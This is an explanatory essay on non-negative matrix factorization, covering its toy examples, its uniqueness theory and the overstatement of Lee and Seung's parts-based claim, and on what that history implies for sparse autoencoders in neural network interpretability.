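# What the history of non-negative matrix factorization teaches about sparse features in neural networks

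## How factorization methods and sparse autoencoders split data into parts

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) describes a large set of data points, such as photographs or documents, as sums of a small number of shared building blocks. It requires every number in the description to be zero or greater, so the building blocks can add to one another but never cancel. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) traces the method to a 1994 paper by Paatero and Tapper. NMF drew wide attention in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung reported that it learns the parts of faces and the topics of encyclopedia articles.

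Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly rewrite a neural network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce for a given input, as sums of a few vectors from a very long list. Researchers hope that each vector stands for one thing the network represents, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. NMF and SAEs belong to the same mathematical family, and users of both hope that a suitable restriction on the sums will make the vectors meaningful. Mathematicians and experimenters have learned a good deal about when this works for NMF. How much of that applies to SAEs depends on which restrictions the two methods share and on what "meaningful" means.

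### The factorization and a small example

Put the data in a matrix X with one column per data point. For n greyscale photographs of d pixels each, X has d rows and n columns. A factorization method looks for two matrices whose product comes close to X:

X ≈ WH

W is the dictionary. Each of its r columns is a dictionary element with d entries, so if the data are photographs, each element is also an image. H holds the codes, and each of its columns lists how much of each element goes into one data point.

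Take three images of three pixels each, with the pixels stacked from top to bottom. Element a = (1, 1, 0) lights the top two pixels and element b = (0, 1, 1) lights the bottom two. The images are 2a, 2b and a + b:

```
    X             W           H
2   0   1       1   0     2   0   1
2   2   2   =   1   1  ×  0   2   1
0   2   1       0   1
```

When only X is known, the equation alone does not determine W and H. The elements (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) also rebuild the same images exactly. Their sum gives the first image, their difference gives the second, and (1, 2, 1) is the third. Each method therefore adds its own requirements, and these determine which "parts" it produces.

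### What each method requires

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires dictionary elements to have length one and be at right angles to each other, but it allows both positive and negative values. If the average image isn't subtracted first, PCA on the three toy images gives exactly the elements (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), rescaled to length one. The element (1, 0, −1) has a negative pixel, which is hard to picture as part of anything, and reconstructing the second image requires subtraction.

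Vector quantization, usually done with k-means, goes to the opposite extreme. Every column of H must contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each data point is represented by one prototype rather than a mixture. Two prototypes cannot reproduce all three toy images exactly. At best, one prototype matches an end image and the other is the average of the remaining two, for example (1.5, 2, 0.5) for the first and third, which leaves a total squared error of 1.

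NMF requires that W and H contain no negative numbers, so X can't contain any either. With two elements, the toy images then have only one exact answer, a and b, apart from order and scale. The first image is dark in its bottom pixel, and since elements can't cancel each other, every element it uses must be dark there too. Likewise, every element the second image uses must be dark in the top pixel. One element must supply the top pixel and another the bottom pixel, so the first two images can't share an element, and each must be a multiple of its own. With other data, NMF can have many answers, and David Donoho and Victoria Stodden were among the first to study when this happens. The measure of error is a separate choice. In *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung (2000) analyzed one procedure that minimizes squared error and another that minimizes a generalized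 Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch from information theory.

NMF does not require codes to be sparse, meaning mostly zeros. Zeros tend to appear anyway because NMF cannot subtract an unwanted element and has to leave it out. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF codes between the extremely sparse codes of k-means and the dense codes of PCA. Patrik Hoyer added an explicit sparseness setting to NMF.

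Semi-NMF keeps the codes H non-negative but lets the dictionary W have either sign. It is used on neural networks because activations often contain negative numbers, which rules out plain NMF. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adopts it for this reason, and *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to activations inside language models. Allowing negative entries also leaves the dictionary less tightly determined, as the toy images show. The elements (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 2) rebuild all three images with the codes (4/3, 2/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (1, 1), which are all positive, so semi-NMF does not favor a and b over them. Plain NMF singled out a and b because it does not allow negative pixels in the dictionary.

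Sparse dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, instead makes sparsity the main requirement. The coefficients and dictionary elements can usually be positive or negative, and the dictionary is often overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the data have dimensions. A penalty on the coefficients encourages sparsity. The two basic penalties are L0, which counts the non-zero coefficients, and L1, which adds up their absolute values. An L1 penalty also needs a constraint, usually that every dictionary element have length one. Otherwise, a method could lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and enlarging the elements to match, without making the coefficients any sparser.

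A penalty on the codes also affects what counts as a part. With a and b rescaled to length one, the third toy image has an L0 penalty of 2 and an L1 penalty of about 2.83. Adding a third unit-length element along (1, 2, 1) to the dictionary lowers these to 1 and about 2.45. Both penalties therefore favor a separate element for the combination, even though it is only a plus b.

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) compares PCA, NMF and sparse dictionary learning on faces and on small patches of natural scenes. PCA produced elements that spread over the whole image on both. NMF produced more localized elements on the faces but not on the natural patches. Sparse dictionary learning did find localized elements on the natural patches, with about ten non-zero coefficients per image.

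### Sparse autoencoders

In classical dictionary learning, a computer solves a fresh optimization problem to find the code of every data point. That becomes slow with billions of them. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, a small network that computes the code in one step. For an activation vector x, which is one column of X, a basic SAE computes

h = ReLU(V(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wh + b

Here V is the encoder's matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector h is the code, one column of H. The decoder then multiplies the code by the dictionary W to give x̂, the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts V, W, b and c to make the following loss small on average:

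‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the L1 term penalizes the total size of the code, and λ sets how much the L1 term counts relative to the error. L0 would be the more natural penalty, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly.

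The L1 penalty also pulls every active coefficient toward zero, including those that ought to be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoids this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the user sets the number of active elements directly. Among other designs, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each element, and BatchTopK fixes the total number of active elements across a batch of inputs.

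Little about SAEs is new apart from the encoder. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as minimizing squared error under different constraints. An SAE's codes are non-negative, but its dictionary can have positive and negative entries, so it is closest to semi-NMF, with a sparsity penalty and a much larger dictionary. The encoder adds another restriction, because one matrix and a ReLU cannot produce every code that a full search could find. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this encoder partly for speed and partly because they worried that stronger methods might find features in the activations that the network cannot access. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) raises the broader concern that an odd result from an SAE may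 reflect assumptions built into dictionary learning rather than the network.

| Method | Where it requires non-negativity | Where it puts sparsity | Dictionary size compared with data dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Nowhere | Nowhere | Never larger |
| Vector quantization | Codes (a single 1 each) | Codes: one active element | User's choice |
| NMF | Dictionary and codes | No requirement; zeros arise as a by-product | Usually smaller |
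| Semi-NMF | Codes | No requirement; some users add L1 | Usually smaller |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Nowhere, or codes | Codes, through L0 or L1 | Often larger |
| SAE | Codes, through ReLU | Codes, through L1, TopK or a threshold | Usually much larger |

The last column shows the largest practical difference between NMF as Lee and Seung used it and a modern SAE. Lee and Seung described faces of 361 pixels with 49 elements, about one for every seven pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use what they call a standard factor of 32, which gives 73,728 elements for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Between 80 and 320 of these elements are active at a time, depending on the setting. Dictionary sizes vary, though. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at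 both 8 and 32 times the dimension, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million elements on GPT-4.

### Why a network might need so many elements

The argument for very large dictionaries is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Any one text involves only a few of the many things a language model may need to represent, so most features are inactive most of the time. Features that are rarely active together rarely interfere, so the network can give them slightly overlapping directions, and a space has room for far more of these than perpendicular ones.

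*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colors in a plane. Red, green and blue are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon color with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. The point alone is therefore not enough to identify the color. If at most two colors may be active, every point has exactly one non-negative code, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three colors.

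With an overcomplete dictionary, requiring the codes to be non-negative is not enough to determine them uniquely, even when the dictionary is known, so sparsity is also needed. It is less certain whether large networks use superposition, which means representing more features than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small networks trained on artificial sparse features. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but they note that this can also happen in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

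### Five things that "meaningful" can mean

Accurate reconstruction does not make a part meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active element at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure, because it would be doing vector quantization with a separate prototype for each activation. Meaningful parts must meet some further criterion, and people who work on NMF and SAEs have had at least five different ones in mind.

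The most familiar criterion is that a part is readable, meaning that a person can tell what it stands for. People judge the parts of face images by eye. In an SAE, they judge features, where a feature is one dictionary element together with the inputs on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description of those inputs that makes sense across varied data. Dictionaries are too large for people to check, so researchers often have a language model label each feature and then measure how well the label predicts when the feature fires. This automated interpretability score can be too high. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well.

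Stability is how closely repeated training runs agree. To measure it, Fel and colleagues take the dictionaries from two runs and pair their elements so that the paired directions are as similar as possible overall. They then average the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

A factorization problem has uniqueness, or identifiability, when only one solution exists, apart from the order and scale of the elements. Uniqueness is a property of the problem, whereas stability describes how consistent the results are across training runs. A problem with a single best solution can still give unstable results if runs get stuck in different local optima, and a problem with many solutions will look stable if every run starts from the same point.

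Even a unique answer may fail to match what generated the data. PCA has only one answer for the three toy images, apart from signs, yet that answer includes (1, 0, −1), which was not used to make them. Agreement with the generating elements is called recovery, and researchers need data they made themselves to measure it. Korznikov and colleagues build 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known vectors, then check how close the nearest dictionary element is to each one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs known and learned vectors one to one, which is stricter because a single learned element cannot count as a match for two true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, and such a list may not exist. The literature often conflates recovery with uniqueness. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define identifiability as recovery of a true dictionary.

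A part may also be something that the system under study uses. This criterion hardly applies to a set of photographs, which computes nothing, but it matters a great deal for a network, because a direction in the activations might be easy to interpret and still have no effect on later layers. Bricken and colleagues want changes to a feature to have downstream effects that fit its description, and they want the features together to account for a significant share of what the layer does. SAE training does not use downstream effects, so they can serve as a separate check. Barez and colleagues list three tests for a single feature: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behavior, and whether its effects match that concept and no other. Passing these tests would show that the network depends on the feature, but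 not that the network is built out of such features. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

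## The claim that non-negativity yields parts

Lee and Seung published their result as a four-page letter in *Nature* on 21 October 1999. They started from evidence in psychology and physiology that the brain recognizes a whole through its parts. Little was known about how a brain or a computer might learn those parts. Lee and Seung proposed that, for at least some data, allowing no negative numbers can be enough to learn them, without anyone labeling a nose or a mouth.

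### Why a ban on subtraction might produce parts

In PCA, an element can add too much light in one place because another element can subtract it, so viewers can infer little about a photograph from what the element looks like. NMF elements can't subtract light. As with the toy images, an accurate reconstruction can therefore use an element only if the image has light everywhere the element does. An element shaped like a whole face has to meet this condition at every pixel, so a single dark region rules it out, while one shaped like a nose has to meet it at only a few pixels and can be used for many different faces.

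The number of elements matters too. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, points out that a few elements have to rebuild a very large number of images, so each element should be something that many images share. Lee and Seung made the related point that NMF is well suited to learning parts from pixels that brighten together, because the pixels of a part do so whenever the part is present, and a non-negative element can only brighten its pixels together.

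Lee and Seung also tied the argument to biology. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and a synapse does not switch between exciting and inhibiting. They suggested that these constraints may help the brain develop sparse representations made of parts. They did not detail such a network in that paper, noting only that it would need inhibitory feedback to compute the codes. In *Unsupervised Learning of Overlapping Image Components Using Divisive Input Modulation*, Spratling, De Meyer and Kompass (2009) showed that NMF is mathematically related to a class of networks in which neurons compete through negative feedback. That makes the proposal more plausible as a mechanism, though it isn't evidence that the brain learns this way.

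The argument requires both matrices to be non-negative, so it does not apply to semi-NMF or SAEs. It also requires images with dark pixels. If every pixel in every image has some light, a faint whole-face element is compatible with all of them, and the ban on subtraction rules out very little.

### The face experiment

Lee and Seung used 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, hand-aligned on a grid of 19 by 19 pixels. They rescaled each photograph so that its pixels had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. They gave no reason for these numbers. The clipping turned every pixel more than one standard deviation below the average into an exact zero, which supplied some of the dark pixels that the argument needs. If brightness followed a bell curve, that would be about one pixel in six.

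They then ran NMF, PCA and vector quantization on the same images, using 49 elements for each method. NMF replaced about 877,000 pixel values with about 137,000 numbers in W and H. Vector quantization produced 49 whole faces. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which looked like distorted faces and many of which looked like nothing in particular. The NMF elements were mostly empty, with small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other features. These features often appeared in several versions, with different shapes or positions. NMF reconstructed each face from only some of these elements.

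The letter also discusses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for elements whose coefficients are statistically independent. On the faces, it gave elements that covered the whole image. Lee and Seung blamed the independence assumption, since the parts of a face tend to occur together. Another version of ICA, which makes the elements independent instead of the coefficients, gave more localized elements, but each face needed all of them in combinations that cancelled. Lee and Seung concluded that sparseness in both the elements and the coefficients "is crucial for a parts-based representation". This is a notable concession, because Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* calls sparseness in NMF "somewhat of a side-effect rather than a goal".

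Hoyer reproduced the face result on the same photographs, and Gillis shows a similar set of 49 elements. But on a second collection of faces that were less precisely aligned, Hoyer got elements that covered the whole face.

### The update rule

Finding the best W and H is hard in general, so Lee and Seung started from random positive numbers and improved them in small rounds. The rule for the amount of element k in image j is

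H_kj ← H_kj × Σ_i W_ik · X_ij / (WH)_ij

The fraction is the true brightness of pixel i divided by its brightness in the current reconstruction, so it is above 1 where the reconstruction is too dark. The entries of each element sum to one, so the sum is an average of these fractions, weighted toward the pixels where element k is brightest. The coefficient grows if the reconstruction is too dark at those pixels and shrinks if it is too bright. A matching rule adjusts the elements by summing over images instead of pixels, then rescales each element so that its entries again sum to one.

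The toy images from the previous section show how this produces zeros. The first image is (2, 2, 0), and the two elements, rescaled to sum to one, are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). With starting coefficients of 2 and 2, the reconstruction is (1, 2, 1) and the fractions are 2, 1 and 0. The rule multiplies the first coefficient by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, which gives 3 and 1. The next two rounds give 3.5 and 0.5, then 3.75 and 0.25. The second element adds light to a pixel that should be black, so its coefficient halves every round and approaches zero.

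The update rule multiplies each entry by a non-negative factor, so a positive entry can't become negative, and the user has no step size to tune. In their follow-up paper of 2000, Lee and Seung proved that the fit never gets worse under this rule or a similar one for squared error. They also said that the rules are guaranteed to reach a local optimum, but Gillis explains that this doesn't follow, because an entry that has reached exactly zero stays there even when raising it would reduce the error. One simple fix is to keep every entry slightly above zero.

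The rule was only partly new. Lee and Seung acknowledged similar algorithms in medical imaging and astronomy that adjusted just one of the two matrices, and Gillis traces the squared-error version to earlier work that also adjusted only one. But the rule was very easy to use. Hoyer notes that the most basic version of NMF takes two lines of code, and this simplicity probably contributed as much to NMF's popularity as the argument about parts did.

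### The text experiment

Lee and Seung applied the same procedure to 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia. Each column of X held one article's word counts. They removed the 430 most common words, such as "the" and "and", and kept the next 15,276 most common as the vocabulary. They set the number of elements to 200 and ran 50 rounds of updates.

Each element here is a list of word weights, and its heaviest words show its topic. The heaviest words in one element were "flowers", "leaves", "plant" and "perennial". To reconstruct the article on the Constitution of the United States, NMF gave large weights to an element with "supreme" and "court" and to another with "president" and "congress". It gave no weight to the flower element or to one about disease. Non-negativity is easy to justify for text, since an article cannot contain a word a negative number of times and usually covers only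 a few topics.

The best-known example is the word "lead", which had a high weight in two elements. One also contained "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other contained "person", "example", "time", "people", "rules" and "law". Lee and Seung concluded that NMF had used context to separate two meanings of the word. The first list is plainly about metals, but the second is much harder to name because most of its words could appear in an article on almost anything. People later labelled it "leadership" in the publicity for the letter.

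All of this evidence consisted of pictures and word lists that Lee and Seung judged by eye. That is reasonable for the faces, because they printed all 49 elements from each method and the difference between a small patch and a whole face is obvious. The text evidence is weaker, because they printed word lists for only six of the 200 elements and showed no PCA or vector quantization results for comparison. They didn't report a score for how part-like the elements were in either experiment, or compare runs from different random starts. The experiments therefore bear on whether the parts were readable, but don't test stability or recovery.

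### What Lee and Seung claimed and where they drew the line

The title of the letter refers to "the parts of objects", although faces were the only objects that Lee and Seung tested. In the abstract, they first make the narrower claim that their algorithm can learn parts of faces and semantic features of text, which their experiments support. They then make the general causal claim, without any conditions on the data, that non-negativity constraints "lead to a parts-based representation" because the constraints allow only additive combinations.

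Near the end of the paper, Lee and Seung wrote that their success "does not imply that the method can learn parts from any database". They expected trouble with objects photographed from extremely different viewpoints and with highly articulated objects (those with many moving parts). Such cases would probably need a model with several layers of hidden variables, while NMF has only one. Non-negativity constraints might help there too, but Lee and Seung added that "we do not claim that they are sufficient in themselves". They also noted that NMF learns nothing about how parts fit together.

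The last quotation is about the layered models for difficult images, so it is narrower than it looks out of context. Still, the full letter makes clear that Lee and Seung did not expect NMF to find parts everywhere.

Their caveats did not cover the problem with the second set of frontal faces. Those faces are neither highly articulated nor seen from extreme angles, so by the letter's own account NMF should have handled them. Lee and Seung reported the hand alignment and the clipping as methods, without suggesting that the result might depend on them. Their result was correct, but they explained it too simply by attributing it to the non-negativity constraint alone, when it depended on both the constraint and the preparation of the images.

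### An earlier method with a different justification

The factorization was already five years old in 1999, and its inventors had defended it on other grounds. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, wrote the data as X = GF + E, where G and F have no negative entries and E holds the errors. They assumed the analyst knows how uncertain each measurement is, and divided each error by that uncertainty before squaring it. This gives unreliable measurements less weight, which is useful for environmental data, whose precision can vary widely.

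Suppose each column of X lists the amount of each chemical in one air sample. A dictionary element is then the chemical profile of a source, such as a smelter, and its coefficient is the amount the source contributed. Neither can be negative. Paatero and Tapper argued that non-negativity is often essential in models like this. Ordinary factor analysis can return negative amounts, and they pointed out that the usual remedy, rotating the factors, often fails to remove them.

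On this view, non-negativity is a known property of the data, and the constraint rules out answers that cannot be right. It does not guarantee that the remaining answer is right. Hoyer separates this motive, which comes from physics, from the intuition that parts add up to a whole. That intuition suggests only that the constraint "might be useful" for learning parts.

Non-negativity may not be enough to recover parts even when the physics matches the NMF model. Gillis describes satellite images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. A pixel that covers 30 percent grass and 70 percent road reflects 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times that of road, which is exactly the NMF model. Yet plain NMF usually gives poor results on these images, so analysts add assumptions, for instance that each pixel contains only a few materials. If non-negativity isn't enough where the model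 fits this well, it's hard to see why it would be enough for faces.

Lee and Seung cited a 1997 paper by Paatero, but only for an alternative way to minimize squared error.

### How the claim lost its limits

The first overstatements appeared in the publicity, and the authors contributed to them. MIT News' *Novel computer program mimics brain's ability to recognize patterns in large collections*, the text of a Bell Labs release, called NMF "the world's first computer algorithm that mimics a key aspect of intelligence" and quoted Lee as saying that it "learns about the world in much the same way that people would". In MIT's own version, *Algorithm mimics brain's ability to learn complex object parts*, Lee compared the method to Mr. Potato Head and described it as "automatically generating a set of parts" for a class of objects. Neither release mentions the limits stated in the letter. Both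 list ears among the features the program found, but the letter does not.

People at Bell Labs had talked this way before. Law's *Bell Labs and the neural network, 1986–1996* describes how researchers, executives and spokespeople there used the language of neurophysiology, in papers and with the press, to promote networks that read handwritten digits. Newspapers varied in how much of this language they repeated. The Register's *Official* (1999) had a headline about brains being better than computers, "but not for long". Eisenberg's *A Digital Brain Makes Connections* (1999), in the New York Times, was more careful and noted that the program could recognize patterns but could not yet work out what they meant. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, told Eisenberg that the program was a novel way of "automatically finding features" in large data sets.

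Lee and Seung became more modest in their technical writing. Their 2000 paper calls non-negativity "a useful constraint" that "can learn a parts representation of the data". Others then exaggerated their claim, including their best-known critics, Donoho and Stodden. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), they wrote that Lee and Seung had claimed NMF was particularly suited to pictures of an object "in many articulations and poses". Lee and Seung's letter had named highly articulated objects as a likely failure. Donoho and Stodden's question about when the parts are correct was still a good one, but they set out in part to test a claim that Lee and Seung had declined to make.

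Later authors often gave the strong version in their opening pages even when they knew its problems. In the abstract of *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis writes that NMF "automatically extracts sparse and meaningful features", but he explains in the body that a data set usually has several equivalent factorizations, which can imply different topics for the same documents. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) has a similar sentence in its introduction, although its purpose is to obtain the sparseness and uniqueness that plain NMF may not provide. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) makes the strongest claim of the three, that NMF "inherently leads to a parts-based representation". No new experiment justified the change from "able to learn" to "inherently leads to".

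Later papers still mentioned these limits, though. *A Very Fast Algorithm for Matrix Factorization* (2010) cites a 2001 finding that the parts are not necessarily localized. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) refers to a "so-called" parts-based representation and warns that the same algorithm can produce different factors when its settings change slightly. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) calls the original face elements "clearly parts-based", which is true of those faces, and presents NMF as a model for data whose parts do not overlap.

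The claim has since reached researchers who study neural networks. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, Barez and colleagues write that NMF features are easier to interpret because each one contributes positively. They also say that NMF has a unique answer under assumptions such as separability. Their summary table omits these assumptions and lists "uniqueness guarantees" as a strength of the method, next to "parts-based interpretation". A reader who saw only the table would take away a stronger claim than the one Lee and Seung published in 1999. The survey also describes separability as requiring a nearly pure example of each feature, whereas Donoho and Stodden, whom it cites for the condition, require a pixel that only one part switches on.

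## The view that only certain data have recoverable parts

Lee and Seung warned that NMF would not learn parts from every database, but they gave no way to tell in advance which databases would work. Donoho and Stodden tried to provide one in 2003. They asked when data have only one non-negative factorization, and when that factorization is correct. For the second question, they asked whether NMF would recover the parts from images made by adding parts together.

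Donoho and Stodden concluded that non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) would recover the parts of data that meet some demanding conditions. Later mathematicians found gaps in their theorem, weakened the conditions and worked out how hard the problem is in general. They kept the view that whether NMF can recover parts depends on the data.

### Factorizations as cones

An image with d pixels can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, with one coordinate per pixel. Pixel values are never negative, so every image lies in the region where all coordinates are zero or more, called the positive orthant. With two pixels, this region is the upper right quarter of the plane.

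The images that non-negative amounts of the dictionary elements can produce fill a cone, whose edges are the arrows from the origin through each element. An exact factorization with non-negative codes is therefore a cone that contains every data point. NMF also requires the dictionary to be non-negative, so its cone, which has r edges, must stay inside the orthant. The factorization is unique if only one such cone exists.

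Take two images of two pixels each, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two different dictionaries rebuild them exactly:

```
(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)  =  1.25 × (1.5, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.5, 1.5)
(1, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)  =  0.25 × (1.5, 0.5) + 1.25 × (0.5, 1.5)
```

Each element of the first dictionary is a single pixel, while each element of the second lights both pixels. A cone in the plane is a wedge, and a wedge contains both images if one edge lies between the horizontal axis and (2, 1) and the other lies between (1, 2) and the vertical axis. There are infinitely many such wedges, and the two images give no basis for choosing among them.

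Adding the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the data rules out the second dictionary, which can produce (1, 0) only as 0.75 × (1.5, 0.5) − 0.25 × (0.5, 1.5), and NMF does not allow the subtraction. The data now reach both axes, so the wedge must cover the whole quarter-plane. It can't be wider because pixels can't be negative, so the dictionary must be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Without that ban, the elements (3, −1) and (−1, 3) would also rebuild all four images with positive codes. For instance, the image (1, 0) is 3/8 of the first plus 1/8 of the second. Elements spanning an even wider cone would also work. Donoho and Stodden point out that every cone sits inside a larger one, so non-negative codes alone never determine a dictionary of two or more elements, whether in semi-NMF or in an SAE.

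### Images with no dark pixels

Full NMF can also have many answers. Suppose every pixel of every image has some brightness, so the data lie well inside the orthant. One possible dictionary consists of the single pixels. Another adds a faint, uniform grey to each of them. With two pixels, for example, a grey of 0.5 gives the elements (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). This narrows the cone, but if the grey is faint enough, the cone still contains all the data. Donoho and Stodden concluded that the answer can be unique only if the data contain some zeros.

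This view is too broad, because the argument for it uses as many elements as there are pixels, and NMF normally uses far fewer. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a counterexample with six images of six pixels each, built from three elements. Each image combines the elements at strengths 1, α and 0, and the six images cover the six possible orders. Each pixel likewise has brightness 1 in one element, α in another and 0 in the third, with a different order for each pixel. With α = 0.3, every pixel in every image has a brightness of at least 0.09, yet NMF has only one answer. With α = 0.5 it has a second answer, even though the zeros in the dictionary and the codes are in the same places.

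The zeros that matter are therefore the ones in the dictionary and the codes, and even knowing where they are isn't always enough to tell whether the factorization is unique. Uniqueness is hard to judge because an analyst sees only the data matrix X. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) say in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that conditions on X itself would be more appealing but are in general very hard to obtain. Black pixels in the images do help, so Lee and Seung's clipping probably narrowed the range of possible factorizations, but more than one may have remained.

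### Three conditions for finding the true parts

The main theorem of Donoho and Stodden concerns pictures of a figure with P moving parts, each with A possible positions. The dictionary has r = A × P elements, one for each part in each position. The first condition is the generative model, in which each image is a sum of non-negative amounts of these non-negative elements. The second is separability, which requires every element to have a pixel that no other element uses. The third, complete factorial sampling, requires the data to include all A^P combinations of positions. According to the theorem, any exact NMF with r elements then recovers the true ones, apart from order and scale.

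The proof has to rule out both larger and smaller cones. Separability rules out the larger ones. At an element's private pixel, an image's brightness depends only on the amount of that element, so a negative amount would make the pixel negative. Any combination of the true elements that includes a negative amount therefore falls outside the orthant, so a rival dictionary can't use such combinations to extend beyond the true cone.

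Complete sampling is supposed to rule out the smaller cones. The true cone has one flat face for each element, made up of the images that don't contain that element. Every limb position is absent from many of the images, so some data lie on each face. A rival cone inside the true one can contain those data only by combining edges that lie in the same face. If the data on a face include r − 1 independent images, r − 1 of the rival's r edges must lie in that face. Only the true elements meet this condition for every face.

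Data of this kind, however, don't contain that many independent images. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) proved in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that the images always span fewer dimensions than there are elements, because every image contains exactly one position of each part. With four limbs in four positions, the proof needs 15 independent images on each face, but each face has at most 12.

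The theorem fails when parts have only two positions. Two such parts give four elements and four possible images, so a dictionary of the four whole images reconstructs the data exactly, as the true parts do. With three positions, there are six elements but nine images, so a dictionary of whole images would be too large. Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore restate the theorem for parts with at least three positions.

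They also found that adding more positions does not help when a part has a fixed point. Suppose all positions of the left arm light the same shoulder pixel. Every image then contains that light, so one can move it from all the left-arm elements to all the right-leg elements without changing any image. The three conditions still hold, but there are infinitely many answers. The theorem guarantees the true parts only if no part has a fixed point, and most real joints have one.

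### The Swimmer test

Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on Swimmer, a set of 256 stick-figure images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows a torso of 12 pixels with four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb has four positions, and the images cover every combination. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of the recovered elements also contained traces of the torso, which Donoho and Stodden called "ghosts".

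They had expected trouble with the torso because it appears in every image, which breaks their conditions. Pan and Doshi-Velez later showed that the algorithm did not cause the ghosts. Each figure has exactly one left-arm position, so attaching the torso to all four left-arm elements puts one torso in every figure. Attaching half of it to the left-arm elements and half to the right-leg elements produces the same images, as does any other split that adds up to one torso. All of these are exact non-negative factorizations, so nothing in the data favors one over another.

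Adding a seventeenth element for the torso wouldn't solve this, because the torso could still be divided between that element and the limbs. Removing the torso from the images leaves only one possible factorization. In terms of cones, no image lies on the face where the torso is absent, so the data don't determine that face's position. The torso can therefore leak into the limb elements, which resembles feature absorption in SAEs.

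Swimmer is good evidence that the theory predicts what the algorithm does, but Donoho and Stodden designed it to fit the theory almost perfectly. Photographs of faces fit it much less well. No collection contains every combination of noses, eyes and mouths. Lee and Seung's elements also included several versions of the same feature, which probably overlapped, so many of them may not have had a pixel that no other element used. The face result could still be right, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,232 larger photographs and again got recognizable parts from 49 elements. Nobody can check whether those are the correct parts, because there is no list of the true parts of a face.

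### A single answer can still be hard to find

Even when a factorization is unique, an algorithm may not find it. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, so any method that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have none.

The proof takes a slice through the cones, which turns the problem into fitting a triangle, or its counterpart in more dimensions, around a set of points and inside a larger shape. In one small case the larger shape is a square. Two points are the midpoints of its left and right sides, and the other two lie a quarter and three quarters of the way up its vertical center line. Exactly two triangles fit. One has the square's left side as its base and the midpoint of the right side as its tip, and the other is its mirror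 image. Vavasis used the choice between them to represent "true" or "false", then combined many such choices so that a factorization exists only if a given set of logical statements can all be true at once.

The square is also an example where NMF has exactly two answers. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (Shitov, 2016) proves that, for other data, the set of all answers can be as complicated as essentially any bounded set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities.

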